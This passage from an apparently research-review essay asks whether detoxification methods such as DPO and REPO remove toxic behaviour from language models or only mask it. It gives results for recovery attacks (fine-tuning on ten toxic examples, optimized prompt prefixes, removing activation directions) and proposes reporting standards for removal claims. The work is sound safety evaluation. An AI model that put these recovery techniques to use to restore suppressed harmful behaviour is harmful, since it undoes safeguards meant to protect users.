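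Both studies mostly compare components, using a feature direction (the probe) to decide which ones count as toxic. Neither proposes an algorithm for producing toxic text, and only Lee and colleagues add a recovery test. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere could reactivate them. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. Relying on a single probe is also a weakness, because when Yang and colleagues used three directions for toxicity in GPT-2, the same neuron often pointed toward toxicity along one and away from it along another.

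### Trying to erase the representation

If DPO leaves toxic features in place, one could train against the features themselves. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REPO. A small classifier predicts from the activations after the last layer whether a token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation, and the language model is trained to make this classifier fail. A second loss term keeps the language model's predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

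REPO and DPO were compared under three attacks. One fine-tunes the model on ten toxic examples. Another searches for a prompt prefix that makes the model's activations resemble the original model's. The third finds the average direction in which detoxification shifted the activations and removes it from them.

| Model and method | Original toxicity | After detoxification | Ten toxic examples | Optimized prefix | Direction removed |
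| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.660 | 0.315 |
| GPT-2 medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.248 |
| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.217 | 0.217 |

This evidence is enough to judge all four claims for DPO on GPT-2. Toxicity on the test prompts fell by more than half but didn't disappear. It doesn't stay low on other inputs, since the right prefix raises it above its original level. The toxic neurons remain. Toxicity is easy to restore, although ten examples reversed only 46% of DPO's reduction.

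REPO clearly does better, but "erasure" is too strong a word for its result in GPT-2, where removing one direction per layer undid a third of the reduction in toxicity without any training. The same attack had almost no effect in Gemma, which is encouraging but doesn't establish removal. REPO's classifier used only the final layer, so earlier layers may still distinguish toxic text. The classifier was also very small, and a better one may detect toxic features that it missed. In GPT-2 small, replacing an even simpler linear classifier with this one lowered toxicity from 0.24 to 0.19. The study also lacks a control model that never learned from toxic text, so the slower relearning after REPO could reflect either a missing mechanism or added resistance.

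### Who can change the weights

Outsiders who can only send prompts to a model can't fine-tune it on ten toxic examples. One could reasonably object that recovery by fine-tuning is the wrong test in that case, and that suppression is enough if it holds across inputs. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) likewise counts a capability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, and as erased if none can, even if light fine-tuning would restore some of it. By this criterion, the unlearning method RMU erases knowledge, although retraining recovered most of that knowledge in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

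This criterion makes sense for a developer who wants to know what users can extract, but it covers all prompts, and nobody can test them all. If none of n randomly drawn prompts produces the behavior, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 prompts without the behavior, the rate could still be almost 0.1%, or almost 10,000 failures a day in a service that answers ten million prompts a day. This bound also doesn't apply to people who are trying to produce the behavior, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

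Evidence about mechanisms is useful here, even for closed models, because if the old circuit survives, some context may activate it. For example, eight ordinary exchanges activated caving in the base version of Llama. The optimized prefixes for GPT-2 are another example, although finding them required access to the weights of both the original and the tuned model. A surviving mechanism is a good reason to keep looking for such a prompt, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

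The developer can also restore a behavior by accident. In the two-layer networks, training on unrelated clauses often restored the behavior. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, can bring back information that a model had supposedly forgotten. A result for one version of a closed model therefore may not hold for the next. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model without showing them its weights, so fine-tuning is a realistic attack on those models too.

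When a model's weights are openly released, a claim that a behavior was removed should rest mainly on recovery tests. Anyone can retrain the model, scale seven of its neurons or read its hidden activations, and the developer can't recall the copies. Low scores on output tests are weak evidence of removal, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives two bounds that explain why. The output can reveal very little about a concept if the final decoding step is insensitive to it, but the amount of information in the hidden representations depends only on the earlier layers.

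"Cannot be restored" is too strong a claim for open weights, because people can teach a model things it never knew. A more realistic claim is that restoring the behavior takes about as much training as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. If that takes little training, the release may still be unsafe even though the removal worked.

### Do tools built on a base model still work?

Pandere and colleagues use circuit comparisons in a way that bears directly on removal. From the circuit overlaps they found, they infer that tools built on a base model, such as steering, pruning and probes, should also work on its instruction-tuned version. If so, safety researchers could study the base model and draw conclusions about the deployed one.

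These tools depend on different things staying the same. Pruning a head requires only that the same head still matters. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations, requires the vector's direction to have the same effect. A probe requires the feature to keep both its direction and its usual strength, because a change in strength would make the probe's threshold wrong. A high overlap of heads is therefore much better evidence for reusing pruning than for reusing steering or a probe. Even when the heads are the same, the size of the effect may differ. Pandere and colleagues found weaker effects when they intervened on tuned models, which they attribute to those models already rarely following the false statement.

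A direct test would fix everything about a tool on the base model, including its heads, directions, strength and threshold, and apply it unchanged to the tuned model in chat format. One could then calculate

transfer = (E_base − E_random) / (E_tuned − E_random),

where E_base is the effect of the base model's tool, E_tuned that of a tool built in the same way on the tuned model, and E_random that of random heads or directions. A value of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. The test should also measure damage to other abilities, since a tool can have the intended effect and new side effects.

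Results for other tools are mixed. According to a review of earlier work in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on base models often work on instruction-tuned versions. But a dictionary of features from the first Gemma 2B reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly, and fine-tuning can change the parts of a representation that safety training targets. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested dictionaries at six layers of Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The base model's dictionaries worked in the tuned model at every tested layer except the deepest.

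The direction of transfer may matter for steering. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted vectors that represent a written instruction. Vectors from tuned models worked well in three base models, but those from a base model were less effective. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve math in instruction-tuned models gave the related base models only 28% to 38% of the gain from the base models' own vectors. Both results mainly concern transfer from tuned to base models, but the inference from circuit overlap requires transfer from base to tuned models.

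A failed probe transfer can be especially misleading as evidence of removal. If a toxicity probe from the base model detects nothing in the tuned model, training may have removed the feature or only changed its direction. Training a new probe on the tuned model would help distinguish the two.

### What a removal claim should report

The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that claims should go no further than the demonstrated results. In practice, a report would need to include:

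- **The claim:** which of the four meanings of "removed" it makes, for which behavior, and against which reference model.
- **Access:** whether the people it is meant to stop can only send prompts, can fine-tune through a service, or have the weights.
- **Inputs:** the prompt formats, languages and attacks tested, with the number of prompts and failures.
- **Internal evidence:** which components, algorithms or features the researchers looked for, what they left out, and whether the same method finds a mechanism that they have deliberately hidden.
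- **Recovery:** the data, learning rates and number of steps tried, the same figures for a control that never had the behavior, and any edits that restored it without training.
- **Side effects and later changes:** what else the model got worse at, and whether the result survived quantization and further fine-tuning.
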